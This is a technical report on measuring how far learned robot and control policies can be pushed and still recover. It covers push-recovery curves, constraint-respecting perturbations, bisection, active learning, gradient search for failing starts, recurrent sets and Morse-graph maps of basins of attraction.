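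A higher gain makes the policy less tolerant of delay. If the policy receives the state as it was d time units ago, the state settles at zero only when d is less than arccos(1/k)/√(k² − 1), which is 0.60 for k = 2 and 0.15 for k = 10. With a longer delay, the high-gain policy overcorrects, and the state swings back and forth across the target set. The high-gain policy does better again if the plant becomes more unstable. If the drift is 2.5x instead of x, the low-gain policy has no basin, while the high-gain policy still has a basin of (−0.4, 0.4).

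### Recovery curves

A sweep varies the direction, size, duration and timing of the perturbation. Timing matters for a four-legged robot because a push has a different effect when two feet are in the air than when all four are on the ground. Experimenters usually fix the direction and duration, apply many pushes of each size at random moments in the gait, and plot the fraction of recoveries against size. For a deterministic policy that starts each run from the same state, the curve is a step from 1 to 0, but variation in timing, posture and sensor noise turns the step into a slope.

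One common summary is the perturbation size at which recovery falls to 50%. Another is the smallest perturbation from which the policy fails to recover. For jumps, *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) defines this as the shortest distance from the attractor to the edge of its basin. A sweep gives only an upper limit on that distance, since an untested direction may be worse, and finding the worst direction requires a search. The result also depends on how one measures distance. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses Euclidean distance for a similar quantity, with a warning that it may not suit every system. If the state combines angles and speeds, switching from radians to degrees can change which jump counts as the smallest. The 2025 definition also excludes jumps that have zero probability under the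 chosen reference distribution.

A full curve avoids some of these choices, and two 2026 studies each include one for a learned policy. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) tested a simulated 15-kilogram four-legged robot. A neural network chose the desired body motion, foot placement and stepping rhythm, and a conventional controller turned these into joint torques. While the robot trotted, the researchers suddenly changed its velocity in one of six directions, by 0.5 to 5 metres per second in steps of 0.5. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 60 combinations and repeated the whole test with three separately trained networks.

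Every run with the learned controller survived changes of up to 2 metres per second in all directions. Its 50% survival threshold was 4.19 metres per second to the left and 3.80 to the right, compared with 2.26 and 1.96 for a purely model-based controller. The learned controller survived the largest backward change in 70.3% of runs. Averaged over all 60 combinations, survival was 77.29% for the learned controller and 50.35% for the model-based one. The average depends on which sizes are tested, as Banuş and colleagues acknowledge. If the test had stopped at 2 metres per second, the learned controller would have scored 100%.

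An average over directions can also hide opposite effects. When Banuş and colleagues trained a version that could not adjust its foot placement, the threshold fell by 1.19 metres per second for leftward velocity changes but rose by 0.31 for downward ones. Separately trained networks differed most in survival near the threshold. For a leftward change of 4 metres per second, the standard deviation of survival across networks was 14.7 percentage points, although their thresholds were all between 3.95 and 4.26.

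A sudden change of velocity moves the robot instantly to a new state, so these curves describe slices through a basin, with starts spread over the gait. Banuş and colleagues also tried forces held for 0.2 seconds that would produce the same change in velocity, which for 4 metres per second means 300 newtons. The results were similar, but 0.2 seconds is short, and the one-dimensional example suggests that longer pushes would give different results. They counted a run as survived if the robot stayed up for 5.5 seconds, whether or not it resumed the commanded motion. The learned controller was also trained on sudden velocity changes of up to 3 metres per second, which may explain part of its lead.

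*RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) used a stricter rule, requiring a simulated 35-kilogram humanoid to return to stable standing within 10 seconds. Each push lasted 0.1 seconds and came from one of eight directions, with 200 episodes per force.

| Force (newtons) | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 100% | 100% | 85% | 79% | 68% | 68% |

Training included pushes of up to 200 newtons, so the last two columns show forces outside the training range. Liu then repeated the 150-newton push with altered physics. The policy recovered in 91.5% of runs on a slippery floor, 89% with a 30-millisecond delay and 75.5% with 25% more upper-body mass. With all three changes at once, it recovered in 99%, more than the 93.5% reported for unaltered physics. Liu attributes this to the policy inferring the altered physics from its recent observations. That might explain why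 the policy still recovers under altered physics, but not why it recovers more often than under normal physics. The 93.5% is also hard to reconcile with the 85% in the force sweep, because the push and the physics were supposedly the same and the sampling error on each figure is only about 2 points. The comparison between altered conditions is therefore doubtful.

Push forces can be compared only when the pushes last equally long. Liu's 300-newton push delivers an impulse (force multiplied by time) of only 30 newton-seconds. *ADP* (2026), another humanoid study, summarizes each policy by the largest impulse at which its average success stays above 80%, and the best policy reached 115.5 newton-seconds. That average covers four directions, so a policy could pass with 100% success in three of them and 21% in the fourth. *HAFO* (2025) separates the effect of duration by testing a humanoid in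 eight directions with both constant forces and forces that lasted one second.

The definition of success matters as much as the push. In *LocoWM*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary the direction and size of pushes on a robot with an unsecured load on its back, and measure success by whether the load stays on. A robot that stays upright but drops its load fails this test, though it would pass the one Banuş and colleagues used.

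Two controllers may also have curves of different shapes. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) compares a learned policy with a model-based controller on a shape-changing drone. The learned policy recovered very well from forces up to about 1.25 to 1.5 times the drone's maximum thrust. The model-based controller coped reasonably with larger forces and often reached its goal, but it was not consistently excellent over any range of forces, and the drone often hit the ground too fast. Which controller is more robust depends on the forces the drone will meet.

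### Perturbations that respect constraints

Many systems cannot occupy every combination of values. The weight on a rigid pendulum must stay at a fixed distance from the pivot, and the voltages and currents in a power grid must obey the laws of circuits. A random displacement usually breaks such a constraint, which leaves a state that the real system could never be in. Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022), in *Ambient Forcing*, offer a way to draw random perturbations that keep the constraints intact:

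1. Write the constraints as g(z) = 0, where z lists all the variables.
2. Draw a random vector F that acts only on the variables to be disturbed.
3. Find the directions in which z can move without changing g, and project F onto them.
4. Move the state along the projected vector for a random time between 0 and 1, updating the projection as the state moves.

The state therefore follows dz/dt = P(z)F, where P(z) is the projection at z. For an upright pendulum with a rod of length 1, the weight is at (0, 1). Adding a sideways displacement F = (1, 0) directly would put the weight at (1, 1) and stretch the rod by 41%. The projected displacement instead moves the weight along its circle, and after one time unit it is 50 degrees from upright. A displacement along the rod has no effect because its projection is zero.

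Büttner and colleagues wanted to find the weak nodes of a grid by disturbing one node at a time. Constraints make this difficult because changing the voltage at one node may force changes at its neighbours. In 100 artificial grids of 100 nodes each, they found that perturbations spread only from nodes that carry a constraint or are next to a node that does, so the perturbations remained mostly local.

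Perturbing one variable at a time can give different results from perturbing all of them at once. The ball-shaped basin in 67 dimensions, described earlier, contains every single-variable deviation in the sampling range but almost none of the states in which all the variables deviate. *Identifying nodal properties that are crucial for the dynamical robustness* (2018) gives a less extreme example, a ring of coupled elements that each have two stable states. The whole ring recovered when a very small fraction of the elements received a large push, but recovery was extremely sensitive to that fraction, which ranged from 1% to 8%. Combined deviations can also be easier to recover from than single ones. A pendulum leaning too far to the right may recover if it is already moving left but fail from the same angle at rest.

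Disturbing one variable alone can also miss failures caused by disturbances in another. On a standard test grid, Büttner and colleagues disturbed only the voltages and saw no effect until the disturbances reached about 100% of the normal voltage, far more than a real grid would experience. When they also disturbed the frequencies, voltages left their permitted range under much smaller disturbances, which they attributed to the frequency disturbances.

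### Noise and repeated pushes

Unbounded random noise will eventually carry any state out of the basin, so the useful measures are the probability of return and how long the state stays in the basin. Suppose that noise alone would spread the state in the one-dimensional example by a standard deviation of 0.3 in one time unit. The policies with k = 2 and k = 10 have the same basin, (−1, 1), but a state that starts at zero first leaves it after about 410 time units on average with k = 2 and about 12,300 with k = 10. *Resilience of dynamical systems* describes this average, the mean first passage time, as another measure of resilience.

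Real noise is often bounded, as *From Flows to Maps* (2026) points out, and trajectories may then never leave a certain region. In the example, noise that always stays below 0.5 in size cannot drive the state from zero out of the basin with either gain.

Lindner and Hellmann tested how noise affects a chain of 16 coupled pendulums. They disturbed the chain, ran it for a random time, and counted it as recovered if all its frequencies were close to normal at the end. With weak noise, the recovery probability rose towards the ordinary basin share as the typical run time increased, because more of the disturbed chains had time to settle. Above a certain noise strength, the probability fell sharply because the chain could no longer stay near its normal state.

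Repeated jumps are a simpler case. In the one-dimensional example with k = 2, the policy recovers from a single jump of 0.6, but it does not recover if a second jump of 0.6 in the same direction comes less than 0.45 time units later. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) works out how far apart jumps must be for the ordinary basin share to predict the outcome. It starts from finite-time basin stability, the probability that the system returns to a small region around the attractor within a time T. In the one-dimensional example, this probability is 0.376 for T = 3, as found earlier.

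They choose the small region so that a jump from anywhere inside it has nearly the same distribution of landing points as a jump from the attractor itself, to within a tolerance ε. The independence time is the time by which the finite-time share has come within a second tolerance, δ, of the full basin share β. If successive jumps are at least that far apart, the probability that the system has stayed in the basin throughout n jumps is at least

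(β − ε − δ)^n

Schultz and colleagues tested the result on a damped pendulum under a constant torque, which can either hang still at an angle or rotate continuously. Each jump changed the angle by up to 60 degrees and the angular velocity by up to 5 units, both drawn uniformly. From 20,000 single jumps, they estimated a basin share of 0.9874 for the hanging state. The independence time was about 60 time units for ε = 0.1 and about 100 for ε = 0.01. In simulations with jumps at least 100 time units apart, the probability of staying in the basin at each jump was within 0.01 of the basin share, as predicted. At 0.9874 per jump, the pendulum has about an even chance of leaving the basin within 55 jumps. With jumps every 0.1 time units, it soon left the basin, even in an example where no single jump from rest could push it out.

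## How can the edge of the basin be found with fewer runs?

Most runs in a uniform sample start deep inside a basin or far outside it, so they help little in locating its edge. In *A Model-Free Sampling Method for Basins of Attraction Using Hybrid Active Learning*, Wang, Turner and Mann (2020) simulated a rocking disk that comes to rest tilted either left or right. Of their 1,600 starts on a 40 × 40 grid, only 330, about 20%, determined the boundary between the two basins. An evaluator who uses earlier results to choose each new start can put most of the runs near the edge.

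### Bisection

Bisection begins with one starting state that recovers and one that fails, so the edge must cross the line between them. The evaluator runs the closed loop from the midpoint, then moves whichever endpoint had the same outcome to that midpoint. Each run halves the gap, so narrowing it from length L to h takes log₂(L/h) runs.

In the one-dimensional example, the policy recovers from 0 and fails from 2. Ten runs narrow the location of the edge between them to an interval about 0.002 wide, and ten more do the same on the negative side. By comparison, 1,000 random starts from [−2, 2] would estimate the basin's total width with a standard error of 0.06.

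However, runs that start near the edge take longer. Each halving of the distance to the edge adds about 0.7 time units, so a fixed run length limits the precision. With T = 5, bisection converges to 0.966 instead of 1, no matter how many runs it uses.

With more than one dimension, the evaluator has to repeat the bisection along many lines from the target, because each line gives only one point on the edge. If every line crosses the edge only once, the basin's volume is the volume of a ball of radius 1 multiplied by the average of r^d, where r is the distance to the edge in a random direction and d is the number of dimensions. In 67 dimensions, a direction in which the edge is 10% further away than in another contributes almost 600 times as much to that average, so a few directions with a distant edge would dominate the estimate. If a line crosses the edge several times, bisection finds only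 one crossing. It will miss a pocket of failing starts close to the target unless a midpoint lands in it.

### Classifiers and active learning

A classifier is a function, fitted to starts with known outcomes, that predicts the outcome from any other start. It can therefore map the whole region from scattered runs. *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks* (2021) uses a neural network as the classifier and places the edge where the predicted probability is around 0.5. A fitted classifier can also replace long simulations while a policy is being trained. In *Constrained Attractor Selection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reward depends on whether the next state lies in the basin of a target attractor, which a classifier predicts at every step.

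Active learning lets the classifier choose which starts to run next, usually those it is least sure about. Wang and colleagues combine this with two other ideas:

- Every state along a trajectory ends at the same attractor, so one run labels all the states it passes through.
- To refine the known boundary, the method picks a start close to it, preferring one with a long predicted trajectory.
- To find unknown stretches of boundary, it alternates this with picking the start furthest from any labelled state.

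They tested the method on a simulated mass on a spring near a magnet, a system with two resting positions, using 2,500 candidate starts. The table gives the number of runs each version needed to reach a given F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect map and falls when the classifier puts failing starts in the basin or leaves recovering ones out.

| Method | F1 = 0.4 | F1 = 0.6 | F1 = 0.8 | F1 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
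| Uniform grid | 225 | 441 | 576 | 1,225 |
| Uniform grid, with trajectory states | 9 | 16 | 25 | 64 |
| Starts near the boundary, with trajectory states | 4 | 7 | over 100 | over 100 |
| All three ideas | 4 | 7 | 15 | 35 |

Most of the reduction comes from using the trajectory states, which cuts the runs needed for a score of 0.9 from 1,225 to 64. Choosing the starts carefully reduces the runs by less than another factor of two. Choosing only starts near the known boundary is worse than using a grid at the higher scores, because the method keeps refining one stretch of the boundary and never finds the rest.

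Labelling every position on a trajectory by how the run ended is unreliable if the policy acts partly at random. The labels can also be wrong if the policy has a memory, because a new run started from a position partway along the trajectory, with the memory cleared, may end differently.

When the evaluator chooses starts this way, the fraction of successful runs doesn't estimate the basin share, because roughly half of all starts close to a smooth edge succeed whatever the basin's size. The evaluator can instead apply the classifier to a very large sample from the reference distribution, which takes no simulation, and then correct its errors with a smaller random sample of real runs. If the classifier is wrong for 2% of starts, the correction has a variance of at most 0.02/N after N runs, compared with 0.25/N for plain sampling of a basin with a share of one half. The same precision therefore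 takes less than a twelfth as many runs. The estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor, provided that the runs used for the correction weren't used to train it.

Wang and colleagues tested only a two-dimensional system with two attractors and a smooth boundary. They also argue that there is no need to search inside a basin for patches of another. This assumption is risky for a trained policy, which may fail in a small pocket of states that training missed.

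The "safety network" of Scharzenberger and Hays (2021), in *Learning to Estimate Regions of Attraction of Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, needs no labelled runs at all, but it does need the equations of motion. It starts from a function φ₀ that is negative in a small region around the target, where every state is known to converge, and positive elsewhere. A neural network then learns a function φ(x, t) that satisfies

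∂φ/∂t = min(0, ∇φ · f)

where f is the rate of change of the state. The solution at x is the lowest value of φ₀ along the trajectory from x up to time t. States that reach the small region by then have negative values, and as t grows the negative region expands to fill the basin.

Scharzenberger and Hays tried this on three systems: an artificial one with a repeating pattern of basins, a pendulum, and a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables. They trained each network to satisfy the equation at 10,000 random points and on a regular grid. They judged the results by plotting the learned edge over a precise numerical solution. The two agreed fairly well, although the learned edge of the pendulum's basin wavered. None of the three systems was controlled by a learned policy, and they left reinforcement learning for later work.

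### Searching for a failing start

A perturbation sweep may miss the direction in which the edge is nearest. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, look for the worst direction with projected gradient descent, a technique that other researchers developed to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier. In its simplest form, the search works as follows:

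1. Pick a start at distance r from the target.
2. Run the closed loop for T steps and record the squared distance from the target at the end.
3. Estimate the gradient, the direction in which moving the start would increase that final distance fastest.
4. Move to the point at distance r from the target in that direction, and repeat.

If the search finds a start within radius r of the target whose final distance from the target exceeds a small tolerance, the evaluator reduces r, and otherwise increases it. Bisection on r then estimates the largest ball around the target that lies inside the basin. The same procedure works for an ellipsoid if the evaluator fixes its shape beforehand.

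The evaluator can compute the gradient without access to the network by running the loop once from the current start and once more for each state variable, with that variable nudged. With n state variables, this takes n + 1 runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the policy's input, so the method is practical for policies that act on camera images. One of Havens and colleagues' policies balanced a pendulum from two colour images, which together contain 42,336 numbers. The pendulum has only two state variables, so each gradient took three runs.

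For a pole balanced on a cart, the estimated radius was 0.181 for a policy that received the state directly and 0.283 for one that received images. With two linked poles, which are much harder to balance, the radii were 0.034 and 0.077. Tests of how the method scales used an artificial system with up to 1,000 state variables, whose basin is known exactly. The estimates were slightly too large on average, and the single test with 1,000 variables took less than four hours on a laptop.

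If the run length T is too long, the search has almost no slope to follow. In the one-dimensional example, moving a start at 0.5 slightly outwards changes the final state by e^(−T) times the size of the move, which is 0.7% for T = 5 but only two billionths for T = 20. If T is too short, slow recoveries look like failures.

A single failing start shows that the ball containing it is not entirely inside the basin, provided that the run was long enough to tell failure from slow recovery. A search that finds no failing start is much weaker evidence that the ball is inside the basin, because the final distance can have many local peaks and the search may have stopped at a low one. On the single cart-pole, the estimated balls included some failing starts. Havens and colleagues recommend repeating the search from several random starts and keeping the worst result. However, 1,000 unsuccessful searches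 do not give the 3/N bound on the failure rate, because the search does not draw its starts from the reference distribution. Missed failures also make the estimated radius too large, so part of the apparent advantage of the image-based policies may come from the search missing more of their failures.

### Recurrent sets

Some methods look for a set that lies entirely inside the basin. Traditionally this is an invariant set, which trajectories never leave once they are inside. Invariant sets are hard to learn from data because a small error in a set's shape can stop it from being invariant. For example, if trajectories move outwards before they converge, a set that excludes the outer part of their path is not invariant, even if every state in it belongs to the basin.

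*Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (Shen, Bichuch and Mallada, 2022) relaxes the requirement by letting trajectories leave the set temporarily. A set is k-recurrent if every trajectory that starts in it is back inside at least once within the next k steps. The same condition applies again from the state where the trajectory returns, so if it holds for short runs from every state in the set, trajectories will keep returning forever.

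To conclude that the set lies in the basin, Shen and colleagues also require the set to be closed and bounded, and the target to be the only state in it, including its edge, that any trajectory approaches in the long run. A trajectory that kept leaving and returning would cross the edge infinitely often, and the crossings would accumulate around some point on the edge. That point would be a second long-run state, which the condition rules out. The trajectory must therefore eventually stay inside the set, where it can settle only at the target.

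The condition matters for trained policies. In the one-dimensional example, a run that starts at exactly 1 stays there, so it "returns" to the set [−1, 1] at every step but never reaches the target. An unintended attractor inside the set, like that of the simulated humanoid in *MORALS*, would have the same effect on many more starts.

The algorithm begins with a large ball around the target, draws random starting states from it and runs each for at most k steps. When a trajectory fails to return, the algorithm shrinks the ball until it excludes that starting state by a margin ε. If the ball becomes too small, the algorithm doubles k and restarts. Each failure removes at least ε from the radius, so if the first ball has radius b, at most b/ε failures can occur for each value of k. A single ball fits an irregular basin badly, so Shen and colleagues also used unions of balls with different centres.

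On a two-dimensional test system, a union of 50 balls took 17,481 starts. Most trajectories returned almost at once, so the average run lasted only 3.07 of the 50 permitted steps. The total was 53,756 steps, about as much simulation as 900 of the runs used to compute the true basin on a grid. However, the algorithm was stopped when its set no longer contained any of the failing grid points, which required already having the grid results.

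With suitable k and ε, the updates are guaranteed to end eventually with probability one, and the interior of the final set then lies in the basin. The guarantee does not give a number of runs after which the evaluator can be sure. If the last 3,000 random starts all returned, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the set's volume fails to return. The part of the set outside the basin could still be much larger, since trajectories from many other starts might return once or twice and then pass through that 0.1%.

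### Following a basin as the policy changes

Training produces a series of saved policies, called checkpoints, and measuring each one's basin from scratch repeats much of the work. Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Bayesian Basin Tracking* for physical systems with a parameter that changes in small steps. They run many simulations at the first value of the parameter and count how often each outcome occurs. At each later value, they multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.7, and add the counts from a small new sample.

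This works only if the basins change gradually, so the method also uses each new sample to test whether they have. It computes how probable the new outcomes are given the old counts and how probable they would be if nothing were known about the basin shares. If the second probability is higher, it discards the old counts and draws another large sample.

Haerter and colleagues divided the state space of two low-dimensional systems into 225 boxes and used 225 runs per box for a large sample and 15 for a small one. The method took 8.15 times fewer runs on one system and 5.2 times fewer on the other than using a large sample at every step. On a network of 100 oscillators with 300 state variables, they treated the whole region as one box and needed 5.75 times fewer runs. The root-mean-square difference between the estimated shares and those from dense sampling was 0.043.

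Some of the reduction in runs comes from accepting a less precise estimate. With a forgetting factor of 0.7 and 15 new runs per step, the total count settles at about 50, compared with 225 in a large sample. The estimate also lags behind the true value by about 2.3 steps, so if the basin share falls by one percentage point per step, the estimate will be about 2.3 points too high.

The method could in principle follow a policy across checkpoints, with training time in place of the physical parameter, but Haerter and colleagues did not test this. Basins may not change gradually during training. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work that found abrupt jumps in total reward close to a trained policy, and notes that in chaotic systems a single update can change the reward substantially. A jump in reward makes a jump in the basin more likely but does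 not guarantee one.

The built-in test would detect a large drop but could easily miss a smaller one. Suppose the share has been steady at 0.9, with 20 new runs per checkpoint and a forgetting factor of 0.7. By Haerter and colleagues' formula, the method starts afresh only if 14 or fewer of the 20 runs succeed. If the true share suddenly falls to 0.8, the method restarts about 20% of the time. Otherwise it blends old and new counts and reports a share of around 0.87. An evaluator who suspects sudden changes can use larger new samples or a lower forgetting factor, but either change reduces the saving or the precision.

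Bayesian Basin Tracking follows the size of the basin within each box, not the location of its edge. To locate the edge, an evaluator can reuse the crossing points from the previous checkpoint. At each old crossing, one run just inside and one just outside show whether the edge is still between them. If it is, bisection can continue from that narrow gap.

### Edges that are not smooth

All the methods for locating an edge become less useful if the edge is fractal. The uncertainty exponent, α in the earlier discussion of rounding errors, measures how serious the problem is. To estimate it, an evaluator draws random starts, pairs each with a second start a small distance ε away, and records the fraction of pairs with different outcomes. That fraction shrinks in proportion to ε^α. In the one-dimensional example with starts from [−2, 2], the fraction is ε/2, so α = 1, as for any smooth edge.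 If making ε ten times smaller only halves the fraction, α is about 0.3.

Bisection still converges to a point on a fractal edge, but the search line may cross the edge infinitely often, and different starting endpoints can lead to crossings that are far apart. The crossing it finds is then a poor measure of how far the policy can recover.

A classifier is less accurate when the basin's edge is not smooth, because it has to infer the outcome between labelled starts. On a two-dimensional grid, halving the mislabelled area requires a spacing smaller by a factor of 2^(1/α), which takes 2^(2/α) times as many runs. That is four times as many for a smooth edge (α = 1) and about a million times as many for α = 0.1. Active learning saves few runs when α is small, because a large part of the region is close to the edge. Random sampling still gives a reliable estimate of the basin share for many of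 these basins.

The evidence that learned policies produce such edges is indirect. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that total reward is a fractal function of the policy's parameters if the largest Lyapunov exponent is greater than minus the logarithm of the discount factor. The exponent is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and the discount factor sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is only 0.01 per step. At an exponent of 0.1 per step, making a parameter change a thousand times smaller would only halve the bound on how much the reward can change.

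That result concerns changes to the policy, whereas a basin edge depends on changes to the start state. A fractal edge also doesn't require persistent chaos, because trajectories can behave chaotically for a while and then settle. No one seems to have published a measurement of the uncertainty exponent for a trained policy's basin, although the paired-start test needs only a simulator and the policy.

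## Can short simulations on a grid map the whole state space?

Short simulations can map the whole state space if it has only a few dimensions. The evaluator divides the space into cells, runs the closed loop briefly from each one and records which cells it can move to next. Following these moves from cell to cell shows where a start can end up in the long run. The map covers all the attractors at once, including any that nobody expected. Under one condition, it also amounts to a proof for every start in a cell. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

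### Building a Morse graph

Vieira and colleagues took this method from topology and applied it to robot controllers in *Morse Graphs*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into equal box-shaped cells.
2. Run the closed loop for a short time τ from every corner of every cell.
3. Draw a ball around each end point, large enough that the balls together contain the end point of every start in the cell.
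4. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that the balls touch, which may include the cell itself.
5. Find the strongly connected groups, in which arrows lead from each cell to every other, directly or through other cells. A single cell with an arrow to itself also counts as a group.
6. Read off the attractors and their basins. A group with no arrows leading out contains an attractor. Another cell belongs to that attractor's region of attraction estimate if every path from it leads to the group without passing through any other group.

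The Morse graph is a summary that keeps only the groups and shows which of them lead to which others.

The size of the balls in step 3 depends on the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the distance between two starts can grow in time τ. If the longest distance across a cell is d, the method assumes every start in the cell is within d/2 of some corner. That start's end point is then within Ld/2 of the corner's end point, so balls of radius Ld/2 are large enough.

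### Eight cells worked by hand

In the one-dimensional example with the policy u = −2x, clipped at ±1, the two sides of zero behave identically, so we only need to follow the distance |x| from 0 to 2, divided into eight cells of width 0.25. With τ = 1, the gap between two trajectories can grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72, so each ball has a radius of 2.72 × 0.25/2 = 0.34.

| Cell | Range of \|x\| | Corners end at | Range with balls | Arrows to |
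|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 and 0.09 | 0 to 0.43 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.09 and 0.18 | 0 to 0.52 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.18 and 0.37 | 0 to 0.71 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.37 and 1 | 0.03 to 1.34 | 1 to 6 |
| 5 | 1 to 1.25 | 1 and 1.68 | 0.66 to 2.02 | 3 to 8, outside |
| 6 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 1.68 and 2.36 | 1.34 to 2.70 | 6, 7, 8, outside |
| 7 | 1.5 to 1.75 | 2.36 and 3.04 | 2.02 to 3.38 | outside |
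| 8 | 1.75 to 2 | 3.04 and 3.72 | 2.70 to 4.06 | outside |

Cells 1, 2 and 3 form a group with no arrows leading out, so they contain an attractor. Cells 4 and 5 form another group, because each has an arrow to the other. Some paths from this group lead to the attractor and others lead out of the region, so the graph does not determine the outcome. Every start in cell 4 below 1 actually recovers and every start in cell 5 above 1 fails, but the balls are too large for the graph to show this. Cell 6 has an arrow to itself, so the graph allows a trajectory that stays there forever. No path leads from cell 6 to the attractor, so starts there cannot recover.

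The estimated region of attraction is therefore |x| < 0.75, which is 75% of the true basin. Smaller cells improve the estimate. With cells a tenth as wide, the group around the attractor shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.075 and the estimate grows to |x| < 0.95.

The result also depends on the run time, τ. With τ = 0.1 and the original eight cells, the state barely moves, so every cell has arrows to its neighbours and all eight merge into one group. With τ = 3, the balls have a radius of 2.5, more than the width of the whole region. Vieira and colleagues say that finding the best cell size and run time requires prior knowledge of the dynamics. They chose cells small enough for at least one to fit inside the goal region, and a run time that their computing budget allowed.

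### What the Lipschitz bound guarantees

If L is a true upper bound, a trajectory can move from one cell to another in time τ only if an arrow connects them. Vieira and colleagues use this to prove that every start in the region of attraction estimate reaches the attracting group, including those between the simulated corners. A start in a cell with no path to the group never reaches it. The proof does not describe what happens inside the group. In the eight-cell example, it shows the state ends up within 0.75 of zero, but a policy that kept the state swinging back and forth in that range forever could have the same graph.

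For a trained policy, L is usually unknown. An evaluator can estimate it by running pairs of nearby starts and taking the largest growth in distance, but an untested pair may separate faster, so the estimate may be too low. Some arrows may then be missing, and the proof no longer holds. For example, the policy may fail in a narrow pocket inside a cell whose corners all recover. If the sampled pairs miss the pocket, the method counts the whole cell as part of the basin. When only an estimate of L is available, Vieira and colleagues suggest simulating from a finer grid inside each cell, but how fine that grid has to be depends on the true L.

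A bound that is much too high keeps the proof valid but can make the map uninformative. Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, tested a two-dimensional oscillator in which a stable cycle surrounds an unstable resting point. On a grid of 16,384 cells, a map computed directly from the equations had four groups. With a single Lipschitz bound for the whole space, the map had only one group and no longer separated the resting point from the cycle. The estimated basin still overlapped the correct one by 96%, because nearly every starting point ends up on the cycle.

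Rivas and colleagues avoid the global bound by fitting equations to recorded trajectories and using those equations to calculate where each cell goes. With 50 trajectories, their map of the oscillator had the correct four groups. They also prove that if the fitted end points are always within a known distance δ of the true ones, enlarging each cell's predicted range by δ restores the guarantee for the real system. However, a finite set of trajectories doesn't provide δ without further assumptions. They tested only two-dimensional systems, none with a learned policy.

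### The pendulum comparison

The pendulum comparison at the start of this report tested four methods on a linear policy computed with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard technique. Two of the methods derive a Lyapunov function from simplified equations of motion. One uses the function that the LQR calculation produces, and the other searches among polynomials that are sums of squares. The third method trains a neural network as the Lyapunov function, and the fourth is the Morse graph.

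The original version of the Morse graph method recovered 97% of the true basin with 6.6 million simulation steps, according to *Morse Graphs*. A version that replaces most of the simulation with a statistical model recovered 91% with 120,000 steps, as Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) report in *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees*. *MORALS* combines figures from the two versions, listing the Morse graph at 97% with 120,000 steps, against 98% with 667.1 million steps for the Lyapunov neural network. The table gives the corrected comparison.

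| Method | Share of true basin recovered | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares Lyapunov function | 3% | none |
| LQR-based Lyapunov function | 70% | none |
| Lyapunov neural network | 98% | 667.1 million |
| Morse graph | 97% | 6.6 million |
| Morse graph with statistical model | 91% | 120,000 |

The original Morse graph therefore took about 100 times fewer steps than the neural network to reach nearly the same coverage, not the 6,000 times fewer that *MORALS* claims.

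The Morse graph also mapped the starting states that never reach the goal. It left less than 2% of the state space unclassified, while the other three methods left 61%, because they find only the goal's basin. On this pendulum it found three attractors, only one of which was the goal. When Vieira and colleagues raised the motor's torque limit from 0.637 to 0.736, one attractor disappeared. That attractor was probably an angle at which the motor's full torque balanced gravity.

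### Results on trained policies

The two methods that derive a Lyapunov function from equations need an explicit formula for the policy, so Vieira and colleagues could not apply them to trained neural networks. They compared the Morse graph with the Lyapunov neural network on three systems:

- a pendulum with a trained policy
- a car that cannot reverse, also with a trained policy
- an acrobot (a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint), on which a trained policy brings the arm close to the goal and an LQR policy takes over

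To find the true basins, they ran long simulations from a fine grid.

| System | True basin, share of state space | Recovered by Lyapunov network | Recovered by Morse graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 18.56% | 30.18% | 98.5% |
| Car | 100% | 91.47% | 100% |
| Acrobot | 100% | 13.79% | 98.75% |

The pendulum is the most informative of these tests because every start succeeds on the other two systems, so a method that labelled everything a success would score 100% on them. On the pendulum, the Morse graph took 6.6 million steps, compared with 341.9 million for the neural network. On the acrobot, the Morse graph took about four times as many steps as the neural network.

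On the same pendulum with the same motor, the LQR policy's true basin filled 38.63% of the state space, about twice as much as the trained policy's. The reference simulations lasted only five seconds, so a slow recovery would have counted as a failure, but the result still shows that a trained network does not always have a larger basin than a simple linear rule.

For the car with an LQR policy, the true basin filled 8.6% of the state space. The Morse graph recovered none of it because the cells were too large and 74% of the space merged into a single group. Unlike the other methods, it did not label any failing starts as successes.

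A map of the whole space can also help engineers combine policies. One hand-designed controller brought the car to its goal from about 71% of the state space. Vieira and colleagues gave a second copy of the controller a different goal, inside the first copy's basin. The second copy's basin contained every start from which the first copy failed, so the two together covered the whole space.

### Why the grid fails in many dimensions

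With 128 intervals per axis, a grid has 16,384 cells in two dimensions and 128^10, or about 10^21, in ten. A computer that processed a billion cells per second would need about 37,000 years to process the ten-dimensional grid once. Even with only 32 intervals per axis, the grid for the four-dimensional acrobot had about a million cells and took over a billion simulation steps.

Vieira and colleagues reduce the amount of simulation by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts where each starting state will end up and how uncertain that prediction is. They compute the graph from the predictions and use the uncertainty, in place of the Lipschitz bound, to decide how far to enlarge each cell's range. For the car with a trained policy, this reduced the simulation from 520 million steps to 10,000.

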